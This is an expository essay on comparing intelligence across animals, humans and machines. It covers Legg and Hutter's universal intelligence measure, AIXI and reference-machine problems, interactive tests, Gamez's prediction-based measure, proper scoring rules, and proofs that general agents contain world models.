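The tasks that reveal *g* also differ between species. A-not-B had the highest loading among the tamarins, but healthy adult humans would all pass it, and a test that everyone passes can't correlate with anything. Flaim and Blaisdell note that children's skill at learning which picture brings a reward was unrelated to their IQ scores, while comparably simple tasks do relate to the general factor in mice and birds. In people, the relationship appears with harder tasks, such as learning three responses to one word.

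Researchers could give mice and humans the same battery of tests and extract a factor from the combined scores, but that factor might differ greatly from the *g* in either species. In a hypothetical battery with a number puzzle and a scent-tracking task, individuals who are good at one task tend to be good at the other within each species, so each species has its own *g*. But humans are much better at the puzzle and mice at the tracking, so the correlation is negative in the combined sample.

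Banerjee and colleagues try to connect differences within a species to differences between species. Their general factor predicted 64.5% of comparisons between tamarins, whereas an earlier analysis of groups of primates, using the same kind of model, predicted 85%. They infer that primate groups differ in general ability by much more than individual tamarins do. This inference depends on the two factors being similar and the data being equally noisy. The second assumption is doubtful because averaging across a group evens out the errors of individual animals, which should make groups easier to predict even if the real differences between them are no larger. To learn how far apart two species are, researchers have to compare their actual scores on shared tests, even though differences in senses and motivation make those scores hard to compare. The factor Krakauer found among language models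 has the same limitation, since it describes how those models differ from one another and cannot place any of them above or below a person.

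## Universal intelligence as success in all possible environments

An IQ score gives a person's rank among people of the same age. Machines have no such reference group, because engineers keep building new machines, and some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) therefore proposed a scale that needs no reference group and does not mention humans. They had collected 70 definitions of intelligence, and summarised their common core as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then defined each part of this phrase mathematically, taking "a wide range of environments" to include every environment that a computer could simulate.

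### Agents, environments and rewards

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Mathematically, an agent is only a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history, so it could be a program, a crow or a person pressing buttons.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best guess is always one. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, and the best guess is two. An intelligent player would notice the bias after enough rounds and change its guess.

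The reward takes the place of instructions. A tester can't explain the rules of a game to a dog, or to an arbitrary machine, but can reward the right moves, as animal trainers do. The drawback is that the agent has to discover the task as well as solve it, and a single score combines both abilities.

Rewards also arrive at different times. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up at round 640. Which agent did better therefore depends on how much weight later rewards get. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing that weighting themselves by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time, and an agent's success in it is the agent's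 expected total reward.

### Kolmogorov complexity

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence should be preferred. IQ tests rely on the same principle. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58, and a test-taker who gives that answer gets no marks.

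They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Of the 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, fewer than one in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

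The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. This differs from how hard the environment is for an agent. A richly detailed world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex, but every agent succeeds in it.

### The formula

Let *K*(*μ*) be the complexity of environment *μ*, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) the total reward that agent *π* can expect there. The agent's universal intelligence is

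Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum covers all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight. They object that a genius who was careless with simple things would score badly.

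Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks very low. It can only play chess, which has little weight in the formula because its rules take many bits to describe. A basic learning program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation ranks higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

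A program that also plans ahead ranks higher still. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward. It can also climb the slide for no reward, then slide down in the next round for 16 times the reward that resting would give in that round. All rewards halve every round. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, while one that keeps climbing and sliding collects 1/3.

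Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Proving that a 50-bit program is the shortest description of an environment requires showing that no shorter program gives the same result. Some of the shorter programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell every such program from one that is slow but will finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a good definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can only check for some patterns.

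AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because it relies on the same uncomputable complexities. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank, but they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

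The scale has no natural zero either. An agent that acts at random scores above zero, because some environments pay out whatever it does.

### Changing the reference computer

The weights also depend on the reference computer. Suppose agent A earns a reward of 1 in environment X and nothing elsewhere, while agent B earns 1 in environment Y and nothing elsewhere. If X has a complexity of 2 and Y has a complexity of 3, A scores 2^(−2) = 0.25 and B scores 2^(−3) = 0.125. On another computer, the shortest program for X might take 3 bits and the shortest for Y only 2. Then A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.25, although neither agent has changed.

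For many uses of Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of computer hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a suitable translation program, so switching computers changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits. An extra thousand bits make little difference to a string whose complexity is a trillion bits. But in the formula for universal intelligence, the complexity is an exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

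Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that when all computable environments count, no agent does better than another under every choice of weights. If two agents act differently in some situation, there is an environment that leads to that situation and then gives full reward forever to any agent that acts as the first one did, and nothing to the rest. Another environment does the reverse. So no agent dominates even a random one, and the ranking depends entirely on the weights.

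The choice of weights can move an agent's score across almost the entire scale. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. On some reference computer, this environment has 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference computer puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

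AIXI can also fail because of the reference computer used to define it, which determines its starting weights. Suppose these weights strongly favour an environment that behaves normally while the agent presses the left button, but never gives any reward again once it presses another. As long as pressing left brings a reasonable reward, AIXI will not risk another button, so it never learns whether doing so would really end the reward. A system that only predicts is less vulnerable to bad starting weights, because it sees what happens next whatever it predicted and can correct itself after a limited number of mistakes.

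### Natural computers and restricted environments

Leike and Hutter call the computers in their proofs unnatural. A defender of the scale could rule such machines out, but would first have to define a natural computer. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the computer's basic design, and expected that switching between simple designs would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify natural computers by how easily each computer can imitate the others, but his method gives no stable answer.

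Another proposal is to accept only computers that can imitate a standard one, and be imitated by it, using short programs. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, somebody still has to choose the standard computer. Requiring short programs also may not exclude the troublesome computers. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a computer that makes AIXI obey a rule whenever it expects obedience to earn a reward above 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. For the ordinary computer to imitate this one, its program must include a description of the rule, which can also be short if the rule is as simple as "always press left".

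One could instead choose the reference computer for a purpose. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes one whose structure resembles the real world, so that each challenge has roughly the weight it would have in reality. That would produce a useful scale, but "the real world" would have to mean a particular place. If it meant the surface of the Earth, animals that evolved here would have an advantage.

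One can also restrict the set of environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require that an agent always be able to affect its future rewards, which excludes heaven and hell. The rule would still allow a nearly identical trap, in which the agent's choices change its reward by a millionth, unless it also set a minimum difference. A stricter rule would admit only environments where agents can recover from any mistake. Leike and Hutter note that in these environments an agent like AIXI eventually does as well as possible whatever its starting weights, provided it looks far enough ahead. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reject this rule because many real environments do not allow such recovery. The scores of weaker agents would also still depend on the weights.

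The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a third restriction, which leaves out every environment below some level of complexity. This makes the choice of reference computer matter less, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and the test may become useless for less intelligent subjects, who need simple environments to show what they can do.

These restrictions make the scale more stable but less universal. They may still be worthwhile, since a test doesn't need to include every imaginable trap. But each exclusion is a decision about which situations count, and the formula was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

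### From a definition to a test

The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published in 1998, had already put complexity to practical use. People taking it have to continue series of letters. An easy series is a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the answer is g, because two sequences alternate, one going forwards two letters at a time and the other going backwards from a. The designers calculated each series' complexity with a formula that is computable because it also counts running time. People's scores correlated strongly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. However, simple programs written for the purpose can also do reasonably well on typical IQ tests, and people taking the C-test never have to explore or plan.

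Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an interactive test that an examiner could give to any animal, person or machine and stop at any time. A longer session would give a more accurate score, and the test would adapt to the subject's level. They again count running time as part of complexity, which keeps out environments that take hours to respond. They also let rewards range from −1 to 1 and use only environments where random behaviour earns an average reward of zero.

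In one of their examples, a robot sees three cells and has a button for each. It earns 1 for choosing the white ball, loses 1 for choosing the black one, and gets nothing for the empty cell. The white ball is in the first cell half the time, and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5, one that always presses either of the others averages −0.25, and one that presses at random averages 0. A robot that always chooses the white ball averages 1.

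Hernández-Orallo and Dowe disagree with Legg and Hutter about whether a measure of intelligence should take time into account. Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of their definition, so an enormous table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it worked well enough. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. To Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, an agent that can act sensibly at once, and improve its choice when given longer, seems more adaptable than one that does nothing useful for a long time. So they offer some versions of their test that take time into account and others that don't.

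Legg and Veness kept closer to the original formula. They used randomly generated programs as environments, written in BF, a programming language with eight instructions. Longer programs are less likely to come up by chance, so random sampling gives them less weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity. This saves a lot of computation, since the C-test's method needed more than 2 trillion program runs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. They also ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that random behaviour would average zero.

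Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked as they had expected. The order from worst to best was random behaviour, a program that tracked only the average reward of each action, three increasingly sophisticated learning programs, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter sessions MC-AIXI lost the top place because it learned slowly, while the others stayed in the same order. Rankings of species similarly depend on how much practice the animals get.

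Simple environments were also less dominant than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate suggests. Just under 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and many had more than 20. Small changes to the reference computer, such as a longer list of symbols, had little effect on the results. This is encouraging, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one basic design. The ranking matched expectations, which is weak support for a scale meant to correct them. None of the agents was human, and at 30 symbols many of the environments seemed incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness.

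### Humans and a learning program take the same test

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) built a version of the interactive test with an interface for people, and compared people's results with those of Q-learning, a simple learning program. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the table after seeing the result.

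According to Legg and Veness, each environment had only three, six or nine states, with random connections that determined where each action led. The rewarding and punishing states changed over time, following a fixed random path. The experimenters estimated an environment's complexity by how much gzip, a file-compression program, could shrink its description.

People scored no better than Q-learning. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis from the same project, had said that differences in scores on such a test should match the differences in intelligence expected between the systems. The thesis also describes AI as barely resembling human intelligence, so the test failed by that standard. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the results raised many questions about choosing environments by a universal distribution,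 which favours simple ones as the formula does. The thesis proposes changes to the prototype and discusses adapting its complexity better to the subject and including social behaviour.

Legg and Veness suspect that the environments suited the program, because algorithms handle simple random patterns better than people do. The interface may also have mattered. Q-learning receives each state as a clean symbol, while a person has to work out what the display shows and which parts of it matter. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) give a more extreme example in *On the universality of cognitive tests*. An ordinary intelligence test would have badly underestimated the physicist Stephen Hawking, because he could communicate only slowly, through assistants and speech equipment.

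But the result might also be correct about what the test measures. Legg and Hutter had warned that people might not score highly, and their formula gives the most weight to, roughly, tiny environments with arbitrary rules. Rejecting the test because humans did not win would be like choosing a brain measure because it ranks humans first. A better objection is that results from a few small environments reveal little about how Q-learning performs elsewhere. A plain table of estimates becomes useless when situations rarely repeat, as in conversation or an unfamiliar city, whereas people cope with both. Later researchers reanalysed results of this kind by separating capability from generality.

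The group kept working on the test. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) argue in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that every test psychologists use in practice lacks a mathematical foundation or cannot be given to every kind of subject, and that most have both faults.

### Minds that do not seek the reward

All of these tests assume that the subject wants the reward. Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that tries to get as little reward as possible. The twin knows as much about its environments as AIXI does and plans as well, but it gets the lowest possible score. A low score can therefore mean that a mind is incapable, uninterested in the reward, or very good at avoiding it. A tester might identify the twin because it would consistently do worse than chance, but an uninterested mind could look exactly like an incapable one.

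A weather-forecasting program pursues no reward when it runs, but people can check its forecasts and plan their harvests around them. So Legg and Hutter go too far when they reply that if an agent pursues no goal, its intelligence is unobservable and has no practical consequences. To give the program a universal intelligence score, someone would first have to decide how to turn its forecasts into actions, and the score would partly measure that decision.

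It is also unclear whether rewards belong to the environment or to the agent. The universe contains no reward signal for people. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. But an agent with full control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which interprets what happens and rewards the agent accordingly.

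In real animals, however, the goal system is part of the animal and differs between species. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest giving an ape no fruit for a low reward, one piece for a medium reward and two for a high reward. A person taking the same test might get points on a screen. The two scores are comparable only if the ape wants fruit about as much as the person wants points, and the formula provides no way to check this. David Gamez's measure avoids this problem by scoring how well a mind predicts instead of how much reward it collects.

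## Ranking minds by the accuracy of their world models

A world model is whatever inside a mind lets it predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. Whether a prediction is right doesn't depend on what the predictor wants. So if a person, a dog and a weather program all have world models, a tester could rank them by how well those models match the world, without knowing what any of them is trying to achieve.

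### Creatures that test actions in their heads

In his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett ordered creatures by how they find out which actions work. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed responses, and those with bad responses die. Skinnerian creatures try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons did. Popperian creatures first test actions in an inner model and carry out only those that seem to work there. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that such testing lets our hypotheses die in our stead. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools they got from others, such as words and maps.

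Suppose one creature of each kind comes to a frozen pond. The Darwinian creature walks onto the ice because its kind always does. The Skinnerian creature does too, but if it falls in and survives, it avoids ice afterwards. The Popperian creature imagines the ice breaking and goes round. The Gregorian creature goes round because it reads a warning sign.

Dennett's order resembles the old ladder of nature, but it ranks methods rather than creatures. Each method adds to the ones before it, so people still blink by reflex and form habits. A creature with a more advanced method isn't always better at a given task. A hiker who trusts an outdated map can get lost where a sheep following its usual path would not.

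Whether a mind has a model is a separate question from how much the model covers and how accurate it is. A tide table is very accurate but covers only tides. A six-year-old has some idea about nearly everything she meets, but many of her ideas are wrong. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. This makes sense for an engineer designing a robot, but a scale for all minds has no single purpose, so it offers no obvious way to decide how much a model should cover.

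### When one source of information is better for everyone

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever their options, stakes and earlier beliefs, exactly when the second source is a noisier version of the first. "Noisier" here means that someone who had only the first source could imitate the second by randomly scrambling the first's reports, without observing the world again.

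Suppose one barometer predicts tomorrow's weather correctly 90% of the time, whether the day turns out wet or dry. If its owner reverses one report in five at random, the reports are right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A second barometer that is right 74% of the time on wet and dry days alike is therefore a noisier version of the first. Nobody has a reason to prefer it, because anyone with the first barometer could add the noise themselves. The same reasoning applies to any source and a noisier version of it, which is the easier half of Blackwell's theorem. The less obvious half is that if neither source is a noisier version of the other, each is better for some possible decision.

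Two sources can fail to be comparable even when they are right about the same question equally often. Suppose half of the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous. One forager recognises every poisonous mushroom but also rejects half of the safe ones. Another accepts every safe mushroom but misses half of the poisonous ones. Both judge 75% of the mushrooms correctly. The first forager's judgement is worth more if a poisonous mushroom does more harm than a safe one does good, and the second's is worth more if it does less. The percentage of correct answers therefore can't show which forager knows more.

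Ranking is even harder when minds perceive different things. One mind might perceive colour perfectly but be unable to smell, while another perceives smell perfectly but sees no colours. If colours and smells vary independently, scrambling a report about one cannot turn it into a report about the other. The first mind is better at picking berries that redden as they ripen, and the second is better at rejecting meat that looks fresh but has gone off. Blackwell's theorem therefore ranks neither above the other, though a mind with both senses would rank above each of them.

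So Blackwell's theorem gives a partial order. This order is the same idea as dominance, with every possible decision taking the place of the tests in a battery. The theorem concerns only the information and assumes that decision-makers use it as well as possible, though real minds often do not.

### Two scores for the same forecasts

Suppose a tester avoids the problem of different senses by asking every mind the same questions. The ranking can still depend on how the tester scores the answers. Here are two forecasters who gave probabilities for three events, all of which happened:

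| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Mean squared error | Mean logarithmic loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.333 | 1.61 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

If *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event that happened, the squared error is (1 − *p*)² and the logarithmic loss is −ln *p*. Lower is better for both. A has the lower squared error, but B has the lower logarithmic loss. Both scores are legitimate, since forecasters can expect to do best under either one by stating the probabilities they believe.

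The disagreement comes from the third event, which A thought almost impossible. Squared error cannot exceed 1 for a single event, so A's good forecasts for the other two make up for this one. Logarithmic loss has no upper limit. It is 4.61 for a forecast of 0.01 and would be infinite for a forecast of 0.

Each score corresponds to a different group of people who rely on the forecasts. Suppose each person can pay a cost *c* to avoid losing 1 if the event happens. Someone who trusts a forecast of *p* will pay if *c* is less than *p*. If the event happens, everyone whose cost was above *p* loses 1 − *c* more than if they had paid. If people's costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average extra loss is (1 − *p*)²/2, half the squared error. If people with very low or very high costs count for more, with a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), the total extra loss is −ln *p*.

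Choosing a score therefore means deciding whose decisions matter most. Logarithmic loss gives extra weight to people who could have protected themselves cheaply against a disaster, for whom the difference between a 1% warning and a 40% warning matters a great deal. As with any composite score, some rankings don't depend on the weights. A third forecaster who had given 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 would beat both A and B on both scores, because each forecast was closer to what happened.

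### Gamez's measure P

David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University in London, thinks prediction is the most important part of intelligence. Gamez (2025), in *P*, proposes to add up the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its normal environment, and to adjust the total for the complexity of the predictions and of the environment as the agent perceives it. He hopes this will rank humans, animals and AIs on a single ratio scale, which would let researchers say that one mind is twice as intelligent as another.

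He argues, in part, that measures based on reward don't separate thinking from strength. Suppose two agents both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to do it. The stronger agent gets the reward, although both understood the problem equally well.

An earlier paper, *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Gamez, 2021), sets out the formula. Gamez imagines a person, a dog and a small robot with distance sensors in the same room. The person sees many colours and recognises a pattern on the wall as a map. The dog sees fewer colours but smells much more, and the robot detects only how far away objects are. It would be unfair to judge the person on predicting smells or the dog on predicting colours it cannot see. Gamez therefore compares each agent's predictions with its own later internal states, such as its sensor readings.

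The predictions are probabilities. To compare a predicted distribution *p* with the actual distribution *q*, Gamez uses the Hellinger distance:

*H* = √(½ Σ (√*p*ₖ − √*q*ₖ)²)

This is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all, so 1 − *H* measures how well they match. An agent's score in one environment is

*PI* = (*K*/*L*) × Σ (1 − *H*)

where the sum covers every internal state, every future time for which the agent makes a prediction, and every situation that it can tell apart from the others. *L* is the length of all the predictions written out in full, and *K* is their length after a compression program has shortened them. The ratio is a practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and it reduces the score for predictions that follow a simple pattern.

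To combine scores from different environments, Gamez adds them and multiplies the total by the complexity of all the environments described together, divided by the sum of their separate complexities. Suppose an agent scores 10 in each of two mazes. If the mazes are identical, describing both takes hardly more than describing one, so the multiplier is about ½ and the combined score is about 10, no higher than for one maze. If the mazes have nothing in common, the multiplier is close to 1 and the combined score is about 20.

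Gamez tested the formula on a simple program that moves through a maze of walls, empty squares and rewards. The program senses what is in its own square, in front of it and on either side. It can turn left or right or try to jump forward, and it uses past experience to predict what it will sense after each move. When it has no relevant experience, it gives every reading the same probability. To find the actual probabilities, Gamez first switched off learning and made the program try every move in every position. He then switched learning on and calculated the score as the program explored. The 2025 paper reports an experiment with a maze and another with an agent that predicts time series (measurements over time).

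These experiments show that a computer can calculate the measure for small programs. They don't compare a person, an animal and a machine, so they leave open whether the measure would rank the three sensibly.

### Problems with the ratio scale

On a ratio scale, zero has to mean no intelligence, but an agent that only guesses scores above zero because its predictions partly match what happens. If a sensor has three possible readings and the true one is certain, an agent that gives each a probability of 1/3 gets a match of 0.35. The complexity adjustment reduces this score, because identical guesses compress well, but doesn't bring it to zero. Gamez suggests subtracting the score of a random guesser. An agent that did worse than chance would then have negative intelligence, which he admits would be awkward.

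The total also depends on which internal states the tester counts. Gamez points out that a tester could describe a brain by its individual neurons, groups of neurons or electromagnetic waves, and a computer by its program's variables or the contents of its memory chips. Counting a hundred neurons separately can produce up to a hundred times as many terms as counting their average, and compression offsets this only to the extent that the neurons duplicate each other. He accepts that a tester could try many descriptions of a small system, but may have to settle for a reasonable choice in other cases. A reasonable choice might give a useful ranking, but it isn't enough to justify saying that one system is twice as intelligent as another.

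Gamez also considered taking the logarithm of the total, because scores become enormous for large systems in complex environments. As with the two versions of Rasch's model, the rankings would stay the same but the ratios would change. With a base-10 logarithm, scores of 100 and 10,000 become 2 and 4.

A program could also get a high score without knowing anything about the world. It might create thousands of counters that go up by 1 at every step and predict them all correctly. Each counter adds little after the complexity adjustment, but the program would earn these points in every environment. Gamez suggests giving less weight to internal states with little connection to the outside world, though the tester would then have to decide which outside states count.

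The adjustment for complexity can also raise an agent's score when its predictions get slightly worse, and this problem is harder to fix. Suppose an agent repeatedly and correctly predicts that a reading is equally likely to be high or low. If it adds tiny random errors, so that its predictions are 0.5003, 0.4991 and so on, the match falls by less than 0.1%. But the predictions no longer compress well, so *K*/*L* can rise several-fold, and the agent's score rises with it.

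Calculating the match requires knowing the actual probabilities, which Gamez could measure because his maze was small enough for the program to try everything. Most situations outside a laboratory happen only once. If a tester compares a prediction with a single outcome, an exaggerated forecast can score higher than an honest one. Suppose rain has a 70% chance. An honest forecast of 0.7 gets an average match of about 0.52, while a forecast that rain is certain gets 0.7, because it matches perfectly on 70% of days and not at all on the others. A tester could avoid this by using squared error or logarithmic loss, but would have to choose between them.

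Gamez distinguishes what an agent can already predict from how fast its predictions are improving, and calls these crystallised and fluid intelligence. This addresses the old question of whether a scale measures knowledge or learning. But the definition oddly gives an agent zero fluid intelligence in a maze it knows completely, even if it would learn the next maze as quickly as before.

The measure is still useful for tracking one mind over time. For example, it can show whether a program understands its maze better after an hour than it did at the start, since the sensors and the choice of internal states stay the same. Comparing a dog with a person is much harder, because the adjustments have to correct for every difference between their senses.

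### Knowing what will happen and knowing what to do

Gamez points out that many intelligence tests ask people to predict the next item in a series, so good predictors should tend to have high IQs. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) cites this argument but objects that it is hard to explain intelligent behaviour by prediction alone. For example, anyone who plays with a Rubik's cube for a few minutes can predict exactly how each turn will change it. Their model of the cube is perfect, but most of them still can't solve it because they don't know which sequence of turns to choose.

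Gamez's formula counts the predictions that an agent actually makes, so it would give the same score to a person who can solve the cube and a person who can only say what each turn does, if their other predictions were the same. A defender of prediction could reply that the second person has failed to predict which sequence would solve the cube. But if every failure to find a good plan counts as a failure of prediction, the measure no longer separates understanding from achieving goals, which was its main advantage over measures based on reward.

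Another test in this tradition, *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), asks for more than the next item. It gave AI systems sequences of numbers and asked them to continue each one or to write a formula or program that produces it. A program that just prints the sequence counts as trivial. The idea is that a short program that generates a long sequence has captured the rule behind it. Because every system gets the same sequences, the tester doesn't have to adjust for different senses.

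In one experiment, three time-series programs tried to predict the last digit of sequences of zeros and ones. On sequences with a recursive structure, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while the other two were right barely half the time, no better than guessing. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues measure complexity with their own method, which runs a very large number of small computer programs to see how easily they produce a given sequence. A high score therefore partly reflects agreement with that method. They also do not necessarily expect people to do well on such tests. The questions are the same for everyone, but they cover a very small part of what a mind might know. A system could answer them all without knowing everyday facts, such as that ice breaks.

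### Useful perception and true perception

Any ranking by accuracy assumes that accurate minds are more capable, but the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that natural selection favours useful perception over true perception. They compare what we see to the icons on a computer screen. A blue, rectangular icon helps people open a file, although the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular. In their mathematical models and simulations, creatures that perceive only how much an object is worth to them usually outcompete creatures that perceive how things really are.

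A small example shows how this can happen. Pools of water come in four equally common depths. Pools of depth 1 are too shallow to drink from and pools of depth 4 are too dangerous, so they are worth 0 to a thirsty creature, while pools of depth 2 and 3 are worth 6. One creature sees depths 1 and 2 as one colour and depths 3 and 4 as another. Pools of either colour are worth 3 on average, so the colours don't help it choose. A second creature sees depths 2 and 3 as one colour and depths 1 and 4 as another. Offered two random pools, it gets 4.5 on average, while the first creature gets 3. The second creature knows less about depth, because it sees the shallowest and deepest pools as the same colour, but it chooses better pools.

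In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues replied that animals use the same perceptions for many different purposes. A person may look at a stick to judge whether it would burn well or make a good weapon, but the stick looks the same either way. Suppose the creature in the example also needs to wade across pools, and pools of depth 1 to 4 are worth 6, 4, 2 and 0 for wading. Pools of each colour are then worth 3 on average, so the colours that helped the creature choose where to drink don't help it choose where to wade. To do both well, it needs to tell all four depths apart.

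In evolutionary simulations, Berke and colleagues also found that the difference between useful and truthful perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased. How far this applies to a real animal depends on how independent its goals are. If the best stick to burn were always the best stick to fight with, one judgement of quality would serve both purposes. The result also requires perception to be fairly inflexible, because an animal that saw different colours depending on its goal could use one set of colours for drinking and another for wading.

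Hoffman could still say that four colours need not resemble four depths, any more than four icons resemble the files they open. That matters for whether we see the world as it is, but less for ranking minds by their predictions, since a creature that sees each depth as a different colour can predict as well as one whose perceptions look like water. Both sides also agree that natural selection doesn't favour perceiving facts that have no bearing on any of an animal's goals, so a successful animal may know a lot about fruit and nothing about magnetic fields.

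### What an agent with many goals must know

An individual agent with many goals also needs accurate information about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple kind of environment. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot can react to what it senses without keeping an internal picture of the world. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether an agent could become very capable that way.

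The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps that the agent has to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. An able robot will choose whichever is more likely to succeed.

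Such choices reveal what the agent has learned. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The observer tells the agent to press the button 20 times and gives it two ways to succeed: the door opens more than 5 times, or it opens at most 5 times. The agent has to commit to one of these with its first action. If it chooses "more than 5", the observer repeats the exercise with 6, then 7, and so on, until the agent switches to "at most". An agent that switches at 6 behaves as if the door opens about 6 times in 20, so the observer can estimate the probability at about 30% without looking inside the agent.

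Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let *δ* be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If an action really leads to some state with probability *P*, the estimate that an observer can recover from the agent's choices is wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

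For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that handles goals of 101 steps perfectly, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.10. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model of its environment, provided its goals are long enough.

Relative to how often an event happens, the limit is looser for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, even an agent that performs perfectly on goals of 101 steps could act as if the event were more than five times as likely. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited goals need to learn only the more common events. They also prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Those of Dennett's creatures that look no further than the next reward can manage without a model.

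To test the method, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could complete longer goals, and the environment's probabilities could be estimated more accurately from their choices. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, the same rate as the theorem's upper limit, even though every agent broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. Twenty states are very few, but the result suggests that the link between ability and knowledge does not require agents to be reliable at everything.

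Real animals cannot see the whole state of the world, and their behaviour is partly random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to such cases. According to the paper, an observer can still recover a model from an agent that acts partly at random, but the model is less accurate.

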